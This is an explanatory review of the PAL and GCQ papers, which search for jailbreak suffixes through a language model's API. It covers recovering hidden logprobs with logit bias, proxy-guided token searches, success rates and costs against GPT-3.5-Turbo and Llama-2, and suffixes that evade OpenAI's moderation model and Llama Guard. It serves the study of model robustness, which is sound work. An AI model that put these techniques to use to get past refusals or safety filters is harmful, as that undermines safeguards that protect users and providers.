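# PAL and GCQ: Searching for Jailbreak Prompts Through a Language Model's API

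## What an API reveals to someone searching for a jailbreak

PAL and GCQ are methods for automatically finding a jailbreak, meaning text that makes a language model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. Two research groups published them four days apart in February 2024. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Proxy-Guided Attack on LLMs (large language models), and *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) describes Greedy Coordinate Query.

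PAL and GCQ both derive from a white-box search, which needed the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that the model uses to compute its output. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their commercial models private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text and get text back, sometimes with a few numbers attached. An attacker using the API has only black-box access, to inputs and outputs. PAL and GCQ both depend on the numbers returned with the text.

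### Tokens, logprobs and the loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. To choose the next token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Raising one token's logit increases that sum, which lowers the probability of every other token.

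A token's logprob is the natural logarithm of its probability. A logprob of 0 means certainty, −0.69 means one chance in two, and −9.21 means one in ten thousand. Adding logprobs is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023) recommends summing them to score a whole sequence.

Someone searching for a jailbreak picks a target string, the text they want the model to produce, and adds an adversarial suffix to the request. The suffix is a string of tokens, usually gibberish to a reader, that the search can alter freely. The loss is the sum of the target tokens' logprobs with its sign flipped, so it falls as the target becomes more likely. Suppose the target has three tokens and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each conditional on the tokens before it. The whole string then has a probability of 0.01, and the loss is 4.6.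 A suffix that raised the string's probability to 0.5 would lower the loss to 0.69.

The search often targets the opening words of a compliant answer rather than the harmful content itself. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) targets an agreement followed by a restatement of the request. A model that has started to comply tends to continue, so the attacker need not guess which of many possible answers it would give. The target includes the restatement because a suffix could produce a bare word of agreement by telling the model to forget the request and do something harmless.

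Zou and colleagues also set a stricter task, in which the model had to output a given harmful string token for token.

### One step of GCG

The Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) search improves a 20-token suffix by swapping one token at a time. It uses the model's weights to avoid testing most of the possible swaps. With 20 positions and the 32,000-token vocabulary of Meta's LLaMA models, finding the best swap by testing them all would take 640,000 tests for each improvement.

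Anyone who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the input changes. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly. GCG therefore represents each token as a long vector, with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, and differentiates the loss with respect to that vector. This gives an estimate, for every possible replacement at every position, of how much the swap would lower the loss.

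The estimate is a linear approximation of a highly nonlinear function, so it is often wrong. GCG therefore uses it only to make a shortlist. In the published set-up, the search takes the 256 most promising replacements at each position, draws 512 single-token swaps at random from that pool, runs the model on each to measure the real loss, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. It repeats this for 500 rounds, computing new gradients each time.

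On the exact-string task, this worked for 88% of targets on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open-weight models, which anyone can download. AutoPrompt, an older method that fixes one position in advance and tries replacements only there, worked for 25% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2.

GCG's first step fails against a model behind an API, because the attacker needs gradients to make the shortlist and the API doesn't return them. The measuring step needs only outputs, so it could still work in principle, but testing 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds takes 256,000 measurements of the loss. Sitawarin and colleagues put the cost of that many queries at $18 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, for one harmful request, with a method that failed on Llama-2-7B about half the time. That price would not stop a determined attacker, but it assumes that each query gives one measurement of the loss. On most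 commercial APIs it did not, because the API didn't return most of the scores needed to calculate the loss.

### Borrowing another model

The usual workaround was the transfer attack, which builds the suffix entirely on an open-weight model and then tries it on the commercial one. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, using 25 harmful requests at once, then tested them on commercial models with 388 other requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2.

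Those numbers are high for an attack that uses no feedback from its target, and the way they vary suggests why it worked. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this might be why the suffixes did so well on OpenAI's models. If they are right, the success of a transfer attack depends on how closely the source and target models resemble each other. Running the optimisation for longer does not necessarily help. In one run, the success rate on black-box models rose for the first half of the optimisation and then declined, while the loss on the source models kept falling, because the suffix was overfitting to the source models.

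Transfer fails most clearly when the goal is to make a model output an exact string. Many different replies count as compliance, but an exact string requires the model to rank the right token first at every position. Hayase and colleagues built GCG suffixes on one open-weight model and tried them on another, in four pairings. All four scored 0%, including the two between different sizes of Vicuna.

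A query-based attack instead uses the target model's own responses to choose its next attempt. With the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna as source and the 7-billion-parameter version as target, pure transfer scored zero, while a search guided by the larger model that also measured the loss on the smaller one scored 38.8%. This result clearly favors the query-based attack, though it is a poor guide to commercial systems because both models are small and belong to one family. Research on image classifiers had found a similar difference years earlier. Transfer attacks seldom forced a particular wrong label, while query-based attacks almost always did, using a few thousand queries.

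### What the APIs returned in early 2024

To run this kind of query-based attack, the attacker needs the loss on the target. Getting it depended on optional API features that providers had added for other kinds of customers. Some APIs returned logprobs, either for the full vocabulary or for the five most likely tokens. Some let the customer set a logit bias, a number the API adds to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. OpenAI allows values from −100 to 100 and suggests the feature for a recipe site that wants the word "microwave" to appear more often. A few APIs had an echo mode, which scored text the customer supplied as well as text the model wrote.

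Sitawarin and colleagues tabulated the main services as they stood when *PAL* appeared:

| Company | API | Logprobs | Logit bias | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Messages and Chat | None | No | No |
| Cohere | Chat | None | No | No |
| Cohere | Generate | Full | Yes | No |
| Google | Gemini | None | No | No |
| Google | PaLM 2 Chat | Top five | Yes | No |
| Google | PaLM 2 Text | Top five | Yes | Yes |
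| GooseAI | Completions | Full | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Completions and Chat | Top five | Yes | No |
| TogetherAI | Completions and Chat | None | No | No |

Echo mode was the most useful to an attacker, because one query returned the logprob of every token in the target string, but it was also the rarest. The text of *PAL* names PaLM 2 Text as the only API with the feature, although the table also lists GooseAI. According to Hayase and colleagues, OpenAI let customers get logprobs for their own text until about September 2023. A footnote in *PAL* says this was still available on one older model, text-davinci-003.

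Full logprobs were the next best option, requiring one query for each target token. APIs that returned only text did not let the attacker compute a loss, so neither PAL nor GCQ, as published, could search for target strings through them. The table is a snapshot, and not all later changes made APIs reveal less. Gemini has since gained logprobs, and Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* is a guide to them.

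OpenAI's API revealed more than some APIs and less than others, and it had the most users, so both groups concentrated on it. It returned scores for only the five most likely tokens. When a model is about to refuse, the first word of a compliant answer is rarely among those five, so the API usually left out the score the search needed.

### Recovering a hidden probability

An attacker could recover it using logit bias. OpenAI ended this method in March 2024 by stopping the bias from affecting the logprobs it returned, so the rest of this section describes the API before that change.

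The attacker adds enough bias to lift the hidden token into the top five, reads off its inflated probability, and works backwards. A bias of b multiplies the token's term in the softmax by e^b and leaves every other term alone. The token's odds (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) therefore grow by a factor of exactly e^b, and dividing by e^b undoes the distortion. Written in probabilities, this is the correction that Hayase and colleagues used:

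p_true = p_biased / (e^b (1 − p_biased) + p_biased)

For example, a token with a true probability of 0.0001 has odds of about one to 10,000. A bias of 9.21 multiplies those odds by e^9.21, or about 10,000, which makes them roughly even, so the API reports a probability of about 0.50. The formula then gives 0.50 / (10,000 × 0.50 + 0.50), which is about 0.0001, the token's true probability.

The bias of 9.21 is −log 0.0001, and Hayase and colleagues followed the same rule, setting the bias to minus the logarithm of their best guess at the true probability. They usually had a good guess because they had already scored a string that differed from the current one by a single token, and the rule worked more than 99% of the time. The size of the bias matters because too small a bias leaves the token outside the top five, while too large a one pushes p_biased so close to 1 that rounding erases the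 difference between them, which the whole correction depends on.

Sitawarin and colleagues reached the same quantity by subtraction. They sent the query once without bias and once with it, and used the model's ordinary favourite token as a reference. If p_1 is the reference token's probability, p_y the target token's, and a prime marks the values under bias, then:

log p_y = log p_y′ − log p_1′ + log p_1 − b

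The bias increases the sum in the denominator of both tokens' probabilities equally, so comparing the two cancels this increase and leaves only b to subtract. In the example above, suppose the reference token starts with probability 0.60. The bias lowers it to about 0.30 and raises the target token to 0.50. The formula gives −0.69 + 1.20 − 0.51 − 9.21 = −9.21, the logprob of the target token's original probability, 0.0001.

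This version still works when the bias is too large for the first formula. With b at 30, the value *PAL* gives as an example, the target token's biased logprob is practically 0, so the first formula can't use it. The reference token's logprob is then about −21.3, which rounding barely affects, and the subtraction still gives −9.21. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, proved both results, the first in a more general form, and reported that the first was severely unstable numerically at the maximum bias. They were looking for the internal dimensions of OpenAI's models, not jailbreaks. Carlini and colleagues had the same goal, and recovered logits to 23 bits of precision with a reference token and 11.5 bits with a method that didn't use one.

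The derivation in *PAL* contains a misprint. In the biased query, the target token's term in the normalising sum should be multiplied by e^b, but the printed version adds b to the sum instead. This doesn't affect the result, because both biased probabilities are divided by the same sum, which cancels. The paper is also unclear that the reference token must be the same in both queries, even if the target token has become more probable than the reference in the second.

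The subtraction also assumes that the model computes identical logits each time it is given the same text, but OpenAI's models did not always do so. Sitawarin and colleagues found between one and ten inconsistencies in a typical run and considered their effect on the results insignificant. Hayase and colleagues measured the loss of one fixed prompt and target 1,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.068. The losses of the best and worst candidates kept during their search usually differed by 3 or more, so this noise is very unlikely to have misled the search.

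*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had used the underlying idea a few months earlier. It used binary search to find the smallest bias that makes a token the model's first choice, which equals the gap between that token's logprob and the most likely token's. Binary search needs several queries for an approximate answer, while the subtraction needs two for an exact one. But binary search does not need the API to report biased logprobs, and *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still lists it as possible through OpenAI's API.

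Even the quick method required many queries when a search had to repeat it. OpenAI's API applied one bias to a whole generation, and a bias that suited one position could fail at the next, so the attacker had to score the target string one token at a time. The targets in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests averaged about 18 tokens. At two queries per token, scoring one candidate suffix could take 36 queries, and GCG's 256,000 measurements would have taken more than nine million.

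## How PAL and GCQ search, and what tests on open-weight models show

PAL and GCQ reduce the number of queries in two ways. They use a proxy model, an open-weight model that the attacker runs locally, to reject most candidate suffixes before sending any to the target model. They also stop scoring a candidate partway through the target string once the remaining queries seem unlikely to be useful. PAL saves many more queries this way than GCQ does, but it sometimes discards the best candidate.

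### PAL's loop

PAL starts from a suffix that a white-box search has already tuned to the proxy. In each round, it uses the gradient of the loss on the proxy to shortlist token swaps, as GCG does. It then makes 128 candidate suffixes, each with one swap drawn at random from the shortlist, measures their loss on the proxy, and sends the 32 with the lowest loss to the target model. The candidate with the lowest loss on the target model becomes the starting point for the next round, even if its loss is higher than that of the suffix it came from.

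After each round, the attacker can also fine-tune the proxy (train it a little further) on the target model's replies. Sitawarin and colleagues hoped this would make the proxy behave more like the target model on suffixes close to the current one. Fine-tuning needs no extra queries, because the scoring step has already collected the opening tokens of each reply, but it takes computing time because it updates nearly all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model.

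The researchers expected a proxy to be a fair guide to the target model even without fine-tuning, because language models have much in common. Many learn from the same web crawls, many open-weight models start from the same base model, and developers often train them on text written by the proprietary models an attacker would want to target.

PAL also measures the loss differently from GCG. For each target token, it uses

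loss = max(0, l_c − l_y)

where l_y is the target token's logit and l_c is the highest logit among all the other tokens. The loss is therefore zero once the target token is the model's first choice. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced this formula, now called the CW loss, in 2017 for attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can compute it from logprobs alone, because the difference between two tokens' logprobs equals the difference between their logits.

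### Dropping candidates early

Fully scoring 32 candidates at 36 queries each takes 1,152 queries. A budget of 25,000 queries would run out after 21 rounds, which is far too few for a search that changes one token at a time.

PAL therefore scores all 32 candidates on the first target token before moving to the second. If any candidates make the target model produce that token, PAL sets the loss of all the others to infinity and continues with the ones that succeeded. At the first position where every remaining candidate fails, PAL uses logit bias to recover any hidden probabilities it needs, compares the remaining candidates' losses up to that point, and stops. For example, if three of the 32 candidates produce the first target token and none produces the second, the round takes at most 38 queries: 32 for the first token, three for the second, and three more with logit bias.

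The reasoning is that the later tokens don't matter if the model never outputs the first one. This suits greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely token. But the candidate that matches the most tokens does not always have the lowest loss. Suppose suffix A gives the first target token a probability of 0.45, while another token has 0.50, and gives the rest of the target string a probability of 0.9. Suffix B gives the first token 0.6 and the rest 0.01. The whole string has a probability of about 0.4 under A and 0.006 under B, yet PAL drops A and keeps B. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledged this risk, but said that the reduction in queries far outweighed it in practice.

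### GCQ's buffer

Hayase and colleagues' GCQ is a form of best-first search, which always extends the most promising option found so far. It keeps a buffer of the best suffixes that it has not yet explored. In each round, GCQ takes the suffix with the lowest loss and makes many variants of it, each with a random token in a random position. It ranks the variants by their loss on the proxy and scores only the top few on the target model. If a variant has a lower loss than the worst suffix in the buffer, it replaces that suffix.

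GCQ differs from PAL in two ways. As published, it needs no gradients, because it uses the proxy only to measure the loss. It can also go back to a different suffix if every variant of one suffix turns out badly, while PAL has to continue from the best of those variants.

GCQ also uses the buffer to stop scoring weak candidates early. No target token can lower the running total of the loss, so once that total exceeds the loss of the worst suffix in the buffer, the candidate can't enter the buffer and GCQ drops it. This made the attack about 30% cheaper. The saving is much smaller than PAL's, but stopping early doesn't discard any candidate that GCQ would have kept, except through noise in the API's scores.

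Hayase and colleagues start the buffer with the target string, repeated as many times as will fit, instead of random tokens. This made a large difference in their tests on OpenAI's models.

The proxy and the target model may also split text into tokens differently. For example, the search might settle on the tokens "abc" and "def", while OpenAI's tokenizer splits the same letters into "abcd" and "ef". The target model would then receive different tokens from the ones the search had chosen. GCQ avoids this by turning each candidate back into text and splitting it again for each model before scoring it.

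### Searching without a proxy

Both groups also built versions that use no proxy. Sitawarin and colleagues call theirs RAL, the Random-Search Attack on LLMs. RAL picks swaps uniformly at random, sends them straight to the target model, and otherwise works like PAL. Because it runs no local model, it costs about 40% as much as PAL for the same number of queries.

Hayase and colleagues changed how the search divides its candidates among positions. GCG spreads 512 candidates over 20 positions, about 26 for each. Their version first tries one replacement at every position, then tries more only at the position where the loss fell most, so it can use far fewer candidates in total. The replacements can come from a gradient-based shortlist, as in GCG, or be entirely random. With random replacements, the attacker needs neither a proxy nor the target model's weights.

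### Results on Llama-2

Sitawarin and colleagues tested PAL on Llama-2-7B, which had resisted earlier black-box attacks. They ran the model themselves but gave the attack only what OpenAI's API would have returned. They used Vicuna-7B as the proxy and allowed up to 25,000 queries for each of 50 harmful requests.

The researchers reported two measures. The verbatim success rate is the share of requests for which the model output the target string exactly. The harmful success rate is the share for which two of the researchers, after reading the replies, judged at least one to be harmful and helpful to the attacker. A model sometimes agreed to explain how to make an explosive but then gave a food recipe, which they counted as a failure.

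The PAL paper compares PAL with TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues describe in *Tree of Attacks*. In TAP, one language model rewrites the request in ordinary language and another judges the results. Each round, the attacker model, Vicuna-13B, writes four variations of each surviving prompt, and the evaluator, GPT-4, discards any that are off topic. The target model answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten best prompts go into the next round. TAP needs only the target model's text, so it works on APIs that return no logprobs.

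| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Verbatim success | Harmful success | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 0% | 4% | $3.85 |
| RAL | 10% | 26% | $0.60 |
| PAL without fine-tuning | 38% | 48% | $1.54 |
| PAL with fine-tuning | 36% | 42% | $1.93 |

The costs assume OpenAI's prices for the target model and include renting a GPU for any local model.

TAP sent the target model an average of 66 queries, while PAL's successful runs without fine-tuning averaged 10,700. TAP still cost more, mostly because using GPT-4 as a judge was expensive. The scoring also slightly favoured PAL, since Sitawarin and colleagues read all of PAL's replies but relied on GPT-4's ratings for TAP. Neither difference comes close to explaining the gap of 44 percentage points. TAP was not weak in general, since it succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna-13B. Sitawarin and colleagues argued that methods like TAP can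 only find prompts that the attacker model is likely to write, while a token-level search can use any string.

RAL's 26% is the more surprising result. Its random swaps, guided only by the target model's scores, succeeded on 13 of the 50 requests, against two for TAP. PAL succeeded on 24, but the comparison gave PAL and RAL the same number of queries. For the same money, an attacker could make about two and a half times as many queries with RAL, which would probably narrow the gap.

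### Exact strings on Vicuna

On open-weight models, Hayase and colleagues used the exact-string task without the buffer. They ran GCG with gradients from a proxy model instead of the target model, and measured the loss on the target. They allowed as many candidates as the original GCG, which meant nearly 400 times as many queries as they allowed on commercial models. The results therefore show what proxy guidance can achieve when queries are barely limited.

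This guided search scored 38.8% with Vicuna-13B as the proxy and Vicuna-7B as the target, about half the 79.1% it scored when Vicuna-7B served as its own proxy. The second setup is close to a white-box attack because the gradients come from the target model itself, so its score is best read as a ceiling.

### What the gradients contribute

A second white-box experiment removed the gradients. GCG++ is Sitawarin and colleagues' improved version of GCG. It never tries the same suffix twice, keeps every batch of candidates full, and can use the CW loss. For Llama-2, it also adds a space before the target string.

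The space had the largest effect. Llama-2-7B strongly tends to begin its replies with a space token, and making it begin with a word is much harder. Adding the space to the original GCG raised its verbatim success rate from 56% to 76% after 1,000 rounds. The same change can greatly reduce the success rate on a model without this tendency. In one configuration of GCG++, it cut the rate on Vicuna-7B from 90% to 22%.

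When Sitawarin and colleagues removed the gradients from GCG++ and chose swaps at random, it still reached 78% on Llama-2-7B after 1,000 rounds, well above the original GCG's 56%. Because this version kept the space and the other improvements, comparing it with the full GCG++ better shows how much gradients help. *PAL* gives two results for the full GCG++ at 1,000 rounds, 94% in the main text and 88% in a table of design choices. Sitawarin's doctoral dissertation, *New Perspectives on Adversarially Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2024), repeats both without reconciling them.

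The two numbers probably come from runs with different loss functions. *PAL* attributes the 88% to the space and the smaller improvements, without mentioning the CW loss, which suggests that this run used GCG's ordinary loss. The gradient-free run used the ordinary loss too, so 88% is probably the fairer comparison. Gradients added five successes out of 50 if 88% is the right comparison, and eight if 94% is.

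Hayase and colleagues found something similar on Vicuna-7B. With gradients, their method of concentrating on one position needed about half as many measurements of the loss as GCG to reach the same success rate. Without gradients, it still beat GCG by "about 30%", though they don't define this number. If it also refers to measurements, their method needed roughly 40% to 50% more measurements without gradients than with them.

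Both experiments measured the loss far more often than an attacker could afford to through a paid API. Over 1,000 rounds, the gradient-free GCG++ scored up to 512,000 candidates, while RAL could score at most 25,000. RAL's verbatim success rate on the same model was 10%, against 38% for PAL without fine-tuning. Guidance therefore seems to matter most when queries are scarce. The tests don't show which part of PAL's guidance raised the success rate, because the proxy supplies the starting suffix, the gradients and the filter, and RAL uses no proxy.

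Misleading gradients may be worse than none. On Vicuna-7B, replacing the model's own gradients with those of Vicuna-13B halved the success rate, a much larger loss than Sitawarin and colleagues saw on Llama-2 when they removed gradients entirely. The experiments used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. A plausible explanation is that GCG draws candidates only from its gradient-based shortlist, so misleading gradients can exclude good swaps that a random search would occasionally try.

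The GCG++ results are all verbatim success rates, and a model can output the target string without going on to say anything harmful. Tan's *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* tested GCG on three newer open-weight models and found that judging replies by their opening words greatly overstated its success, compared with GPT-4o's assessment of their meaning. GCG also succeeded less often on the larger models. In PAL's tests on Llama-2, by contrast, harmful replies outnumbered exact matches because the model often complied in slightly different words.

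### When the proxy and the target model disagree

If the proxy is useful for guiding the search, its loss should fall along with the target model's. Sitawarin and colleagues tracked both losses during attacks on Llama-2-13B, with Vicuna-7B as the proxy. When the proxy was not fine-tuned, its loss usually rose or levelled off as the target model's fell.

PAL consistently did better than RAL. It would have done worse if filtering by the proxy's loss removed the best candidates, as this result seems to imply. Sitawarin and colleagues suspected that the two losses generally move together across candidates, and that this didn't show in the plots because they included only the candidate with the lowest loss on the target model in each round. The starting suffix may also have contributed, because a white-box search had already tuned it to the proxy, so the proxy's loss had little room to fall.

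They also compared the final losses of runs on Llama-2-7B with different settings. Without fine-tuning, the target model's loss was lowest when the proxy's was about 0.75, and higher on either side. They interpreted the runs with a lower proxy loss as cases where the suffix had overfitted to the proxy. In runs with a higher proxy loss, the search had done poorly on both models.

With fine-tuning, the two losses usually fell together. Sitawarin and colleagues believed this was why PAL generally worked better with fine-tuning, but on Llama-2-7B, PAL's harmful success rate was 42% with fine-tuning and 48% without. The difference of three requests out of 50 is too small to show that fine-tuning hurt, but it doesn't support the idea that fine-tuning helped on this model.

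## What the attacks achieved against OpenAI's services

Sitawarin and colleagues tested PAL on Llama-2 through a simulated commercial API. They also ran it through OpenAI's real API against two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0613 (June 2023) and 1106 (November 2023). Hayase and colleagues tested GCQ on a related model from September 2023 and on OpenAI's early 2024 content filter. All of these systems are several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how current ones would respond.

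### PAL on GPT-3.5-Turbo

The tests used the same 50 requests, proxy model and 25,000-query limit as the Llama-2 tests. The requests come from AdvBench, a collection compiled by Zou and colleagues. At the end of each round, GPT-3.5-Turbo generated a 150-token reply using the best suffix so far. Two researchers independently marked the first harmful reply to each request and resolved disagreements through discussion.

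| Attack | Version | Verbatim success | Harmful success | Average cost of a success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 0613 | 4% | 80% | $1.34 | 23 | Not given |
| PAL without fine-tuning | 0613 | 28% | 78% | $0.24 | 1,700 | 1,100 |
| PAL with fine-tuning | 0613 | 18% | 84% | $0.40 | 2,800 | 1,200 |
| TAP | 1106 | 8% | 58% | $1.68 | 29 | 17 |
| PAL without fine-tuning | 1106 | 16% | 70% | $0.53 | 3,700 | 1,600 |
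| PAL with fine-tuning | 1106 | 12% | 74% | $0.88 | 6,100 | 3,700 |

The costs and query counts cover successful runs only. The means are well above the medians because a few requests needed far more queries than the rest. Without fine-tuning, 1,500 queries were enough to get a harmful answer to half of the 50 requests on 0613.

Fine-tuning the proxy added three successes on 0613 and two on 1106, too few to show that it helped. It also raised the mean number of queries by about 65% on both. To save money, the researchers did not run RAL, their version without a proxy, on GPT-3.5-Turbo, so it is unclear how much the proxy contributed there.

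### Whether PAL beat TAP

PAL and TAP, the attack in which one language model rewrites the request for another, effectively tied on 0613. PAL succeeded on 42 of 50 requests (84%) and TAP on 40 (80%).

The labelling also favoured PAL, as it had on Llama-2. TAP's figure for 0613 came from Mehrotra and colleagues, who had used the same 50 requests, one-line system message and reply length. But they labelled only one reply per request, the one GPT-4 had rated highest. Judging by their itemised token counts, Sitawarin and colleagues read about 50 replies from a PAL run that used its whole budget. If GPT-4 underrated a harmful reply, TAP could lose a success that PAL would have kept. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledged that this might make their own rates slightly higher, and a slight difference would be enough to erase PAL's lead of two requests.

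Mehrotra and colleagues also hid from their labellers which method had produced each reply. PAL's labellers saw the suffix printed beside the reply, so they could easily tell PAL's gibberish from TAP's ordinary prose. There is no evidence that this swayed them, but borderline cases are common in such labelling, and two labelled differently would close the gap.

The comparison on 1106 is fairer, because Sitawarin and colleagues ran TAP themselves with its recommended settings and read all of its replies. PAL succeeded on 37 of the 50 requests and TAP on 29. A simple test that treats the two sets of results as independent gives about a one-in-ten chance of a gap at least this large if the attacks were equally good. PAL was probably the better attack on this version, but 50 requests are too few to be confident.

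TAP's success rate fell from 80% on the June version of GPT-3.5-Turbo to 58% on the November version, and PAL's fell from 84% to 74%. The labelling is unlikely to explain TAP's drop, since the more generous rule applied to the newer version. OpenAI had probably made the model somewhat harder to jailbreak between June and November.

The results table in *PAL* shows that its leads of 4 and 16 percentage points over TAP are differences in harmful success, although the text describes them as differences in verbatim success. In verbatim success, PAL with fine-tuning led by 14 points on 0613 and by 4 on 1106. The table also shows a higher verbatim rate without fine-tuning on all three models tested, whereas the text describes PAL as losing some verbatim success when it skips fine-tuning. In both places, the text seems to use the symbol for the wrong measure.

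### What a success cost

PAL costs less than half as much as TAP per successful jailbreak when failed runs are counted. Successful runs alone cost an average of $0.40 for PAL and $1.34 for TAP on 0613, and $0.88 and $1.68 on 1106. A failed run uses the whole budget, which Sitawarin and colleagues put at $3.60 for PAL and $5.34 for TAP. Spreading the cost of the failures over the successes gives about $1.10 per success for PAL with fine-tuning and $2.70 for TAP on 0613, and about $2.10 and $5.50 on 1106.

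A more serious problem is that the two prices cover different work. TAP's GPT-4 judge accounts for $4.21 of the $5.34. PAL doesn't need a judge to guide its search, but someone still has to identify harmful replies, and its price doesn't include that work. Sitawarin and colleagues expected a real attacker to read the replies by hand. They had considered using GPT-4 for their own labelling but found it too expensive.

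TAP's cost therefore depends heavily on the price of GPT-4 in January 2024. If an equally good judge cost a tenth as much, TAP's average cost for a successful run would fall to about $0.39 on the older 0613 version, level with PAL, and $0.49 on the newer 1106 version, well below PAL. Renting a GPU to run the proxy accounts for $2.15 of PAL's $3.60 cost. The 25,000 queries to OpenAI cost only $1.45 because each one sends just 40 to 50 tokens and asks for one back.

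### Why so few replies matched the target string

With fine-tuning, PAL elicited the exact target string for only 18% of requests on 0613 and 12% on 1106. Most of the harmful replies did not repeat this string, which appeared in only six of the 37 successful jailbreaks on 1106.

Some replies differed only slightly from the target, using a contraction where it had two words. Others began with the same word of agreement but continued differently, or skipped the agreement and began the requested letter or article.

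Sitawarin and colleagues explained the gap with a formula. For a prompt x, the probability of a harmful reply is

p(harmful | x) = Σ p(harmful | y) p(y | x)

where the sum runs over every reply y that the model could give. PAL works on p(y | x) for a single y, the target string. A suffix that makes this string more likely evidently makes many other compliant replies more likely as well, and the model usually gave one of those.

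The researchers concluded that the standard target string is far from the best choice. They suggested that openings the model had produced might work better. Targeting several strings at once would follow the formula more closely, but scoring even one string through the API takes many queries.

PAL got the exact target string from Llama-2-7B more often than from GPT-3.5-Turbo, but got harmful content from it less often. Sitawarin and colleagues left this difference for future work, but part of the reason may be that Llama-2 sometimes agreed to a request and then avoided carrying it out.

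### How harmful the harmful answers were

Sitawarin and colleagues wrote that the answers they counted as successes posed no immediate threat. Instructions for making a bomb or writing ransomware were too vague for a non-expert to carry out, and less specific than the results of an internet search. The researchers couldn't tell whether GPT-3.5-Turbo lacked the information or was toning down its answers. The short length of the replies, 150 tokens or about 110 words, may also have contributed.

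The paper also sorts the requests into five groups of roughly ten: hacking, terrorism, misinformation, theft, and other dangerous activities. Misinformation was the easiest to obtain from every model. This group includes fake news articles and defamatory letters, which are harmful as text and take no specialist knowledge to write. The 84% is therefore a reasonable measure of how often PAL got past the model's refusals, but a poor measure of how much a criminal would have learned.

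### GCQ and exact strings

Hayase and colleagues tested GCQ on all 574 strings in a set that Zou and colleagues had compiled for the exact-string task. They spent at most $1 on each string.

The target was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues the text it receives instead of answering a message. The proxy was Mistral 7B, a base model with no safety training. A base model is enough for GCQ, which needs a proxy only to measure the loss. Such a model would be a poor source for a pure transfer attack, because it has no refusals for a suffix to overcome.

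GCQ produced 79.6% of the strings for 10 cents or less each, and 86.0% for 20 cents or less. The whole experiment cost $80, an average of 14 cents a string.

Some of GCQ's successes came from its starting prompt, which is 20 tokens long and made of copies of the target string. Language models tend to continue a repetition, and for 161 of the strings, or 28%, this prompt worked without any search. For the remaining 413, the search found a working prompt for about 72% at 10 cents or less and 81% at 20 cents or less.

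Success on those strings also depended on the starting prompt. When Hayase and colleagues started from random tokens instead, GCQ solved only two of the first 20 strings in the set. Twenty is a small sample, but the drop is far too large to be chance. In attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, the starting point hardly affects the result. The researchers took this difference as a sign that attacks on language models were still relatively weak and could improve a lot.

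String length mattered almost as much. GCQ succeeded on 97.9% of strings with 20 tokens or fewer, but its success rate fell sharply for strings longer than the 20-token prompt. Hayase and colleagues suggested that the search may start from a worse prompt because a longer string doesn't fit into it even once, or that 20 tokens may be too few to steer the model through a longer text.

They then retried the 39 longer strings that had failed, using a 40-token prompt and a limit of $2. All 39 succeeded, at an average of 41 cents. The test doesn't show whether the longer prompt helped because it has room for a complete copy of every string in the set or because it gives the search twice as many tokens to vary. Longer strings cost more, and the cost rises faster than the length, because a longer string needs more queries and each query has to include the target tokens that come before the one being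 scored.

Because OpenAI's models did not always respond the same way to the same prompt, Hayase and colleagues tried each successful prompt once more. The target string appeared again for 519 of them, or about 90%. A single repeat can't show whether every prompt works about nine times in ten or whether a tenth of them worked only by chance the first time. For most purposes the difference would not matter to an attacker, since sending a prompt again costs almost nothing.

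### Evading content filters

Hayase and colleagues also used GCQ to attack text-moderation-007, the model behind OpenAI's moderation service, which flags text that falls into a forbidden category. They tried to keep the model from flagging a harmful text by adding a suffix to the text. They searched without a proxy because they had no open-weight model that resembled text-moderation-007.

One 20-token suffix, found using 20 of the harmful strings, left 99.2% of the other 554 unflagged. Without a suffix, the filter missed 197 of the 574 strings, about 34%. If it missed the same share of the 554, the suffix cut the number flagged from about 365 to four or five. A five-token suffix left 94.8% unflagged, but took 40,000 requests to find instead of 2,000. Hayase and colleagues also reported evading Llama Guard, Meta's open-weight safety classifier, with nearly 100% success.

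### Harmful answers and exact strings

PAL's 84% and GCQ's 86.0% don't show which attack is better, because the attackers have different goals. PAL's attacker wants an answer they don't already have, in any wording, while GCQ's attacker wants the model to produce an exact string they wrote in advance. GCQ's attacker learns nothing from that string, so the harm comes from the model having produced it. This may only embarrass the provider, but it could be much worse if other software acts on the model's output, because the string could then be a command to make a payment or read someone's email.

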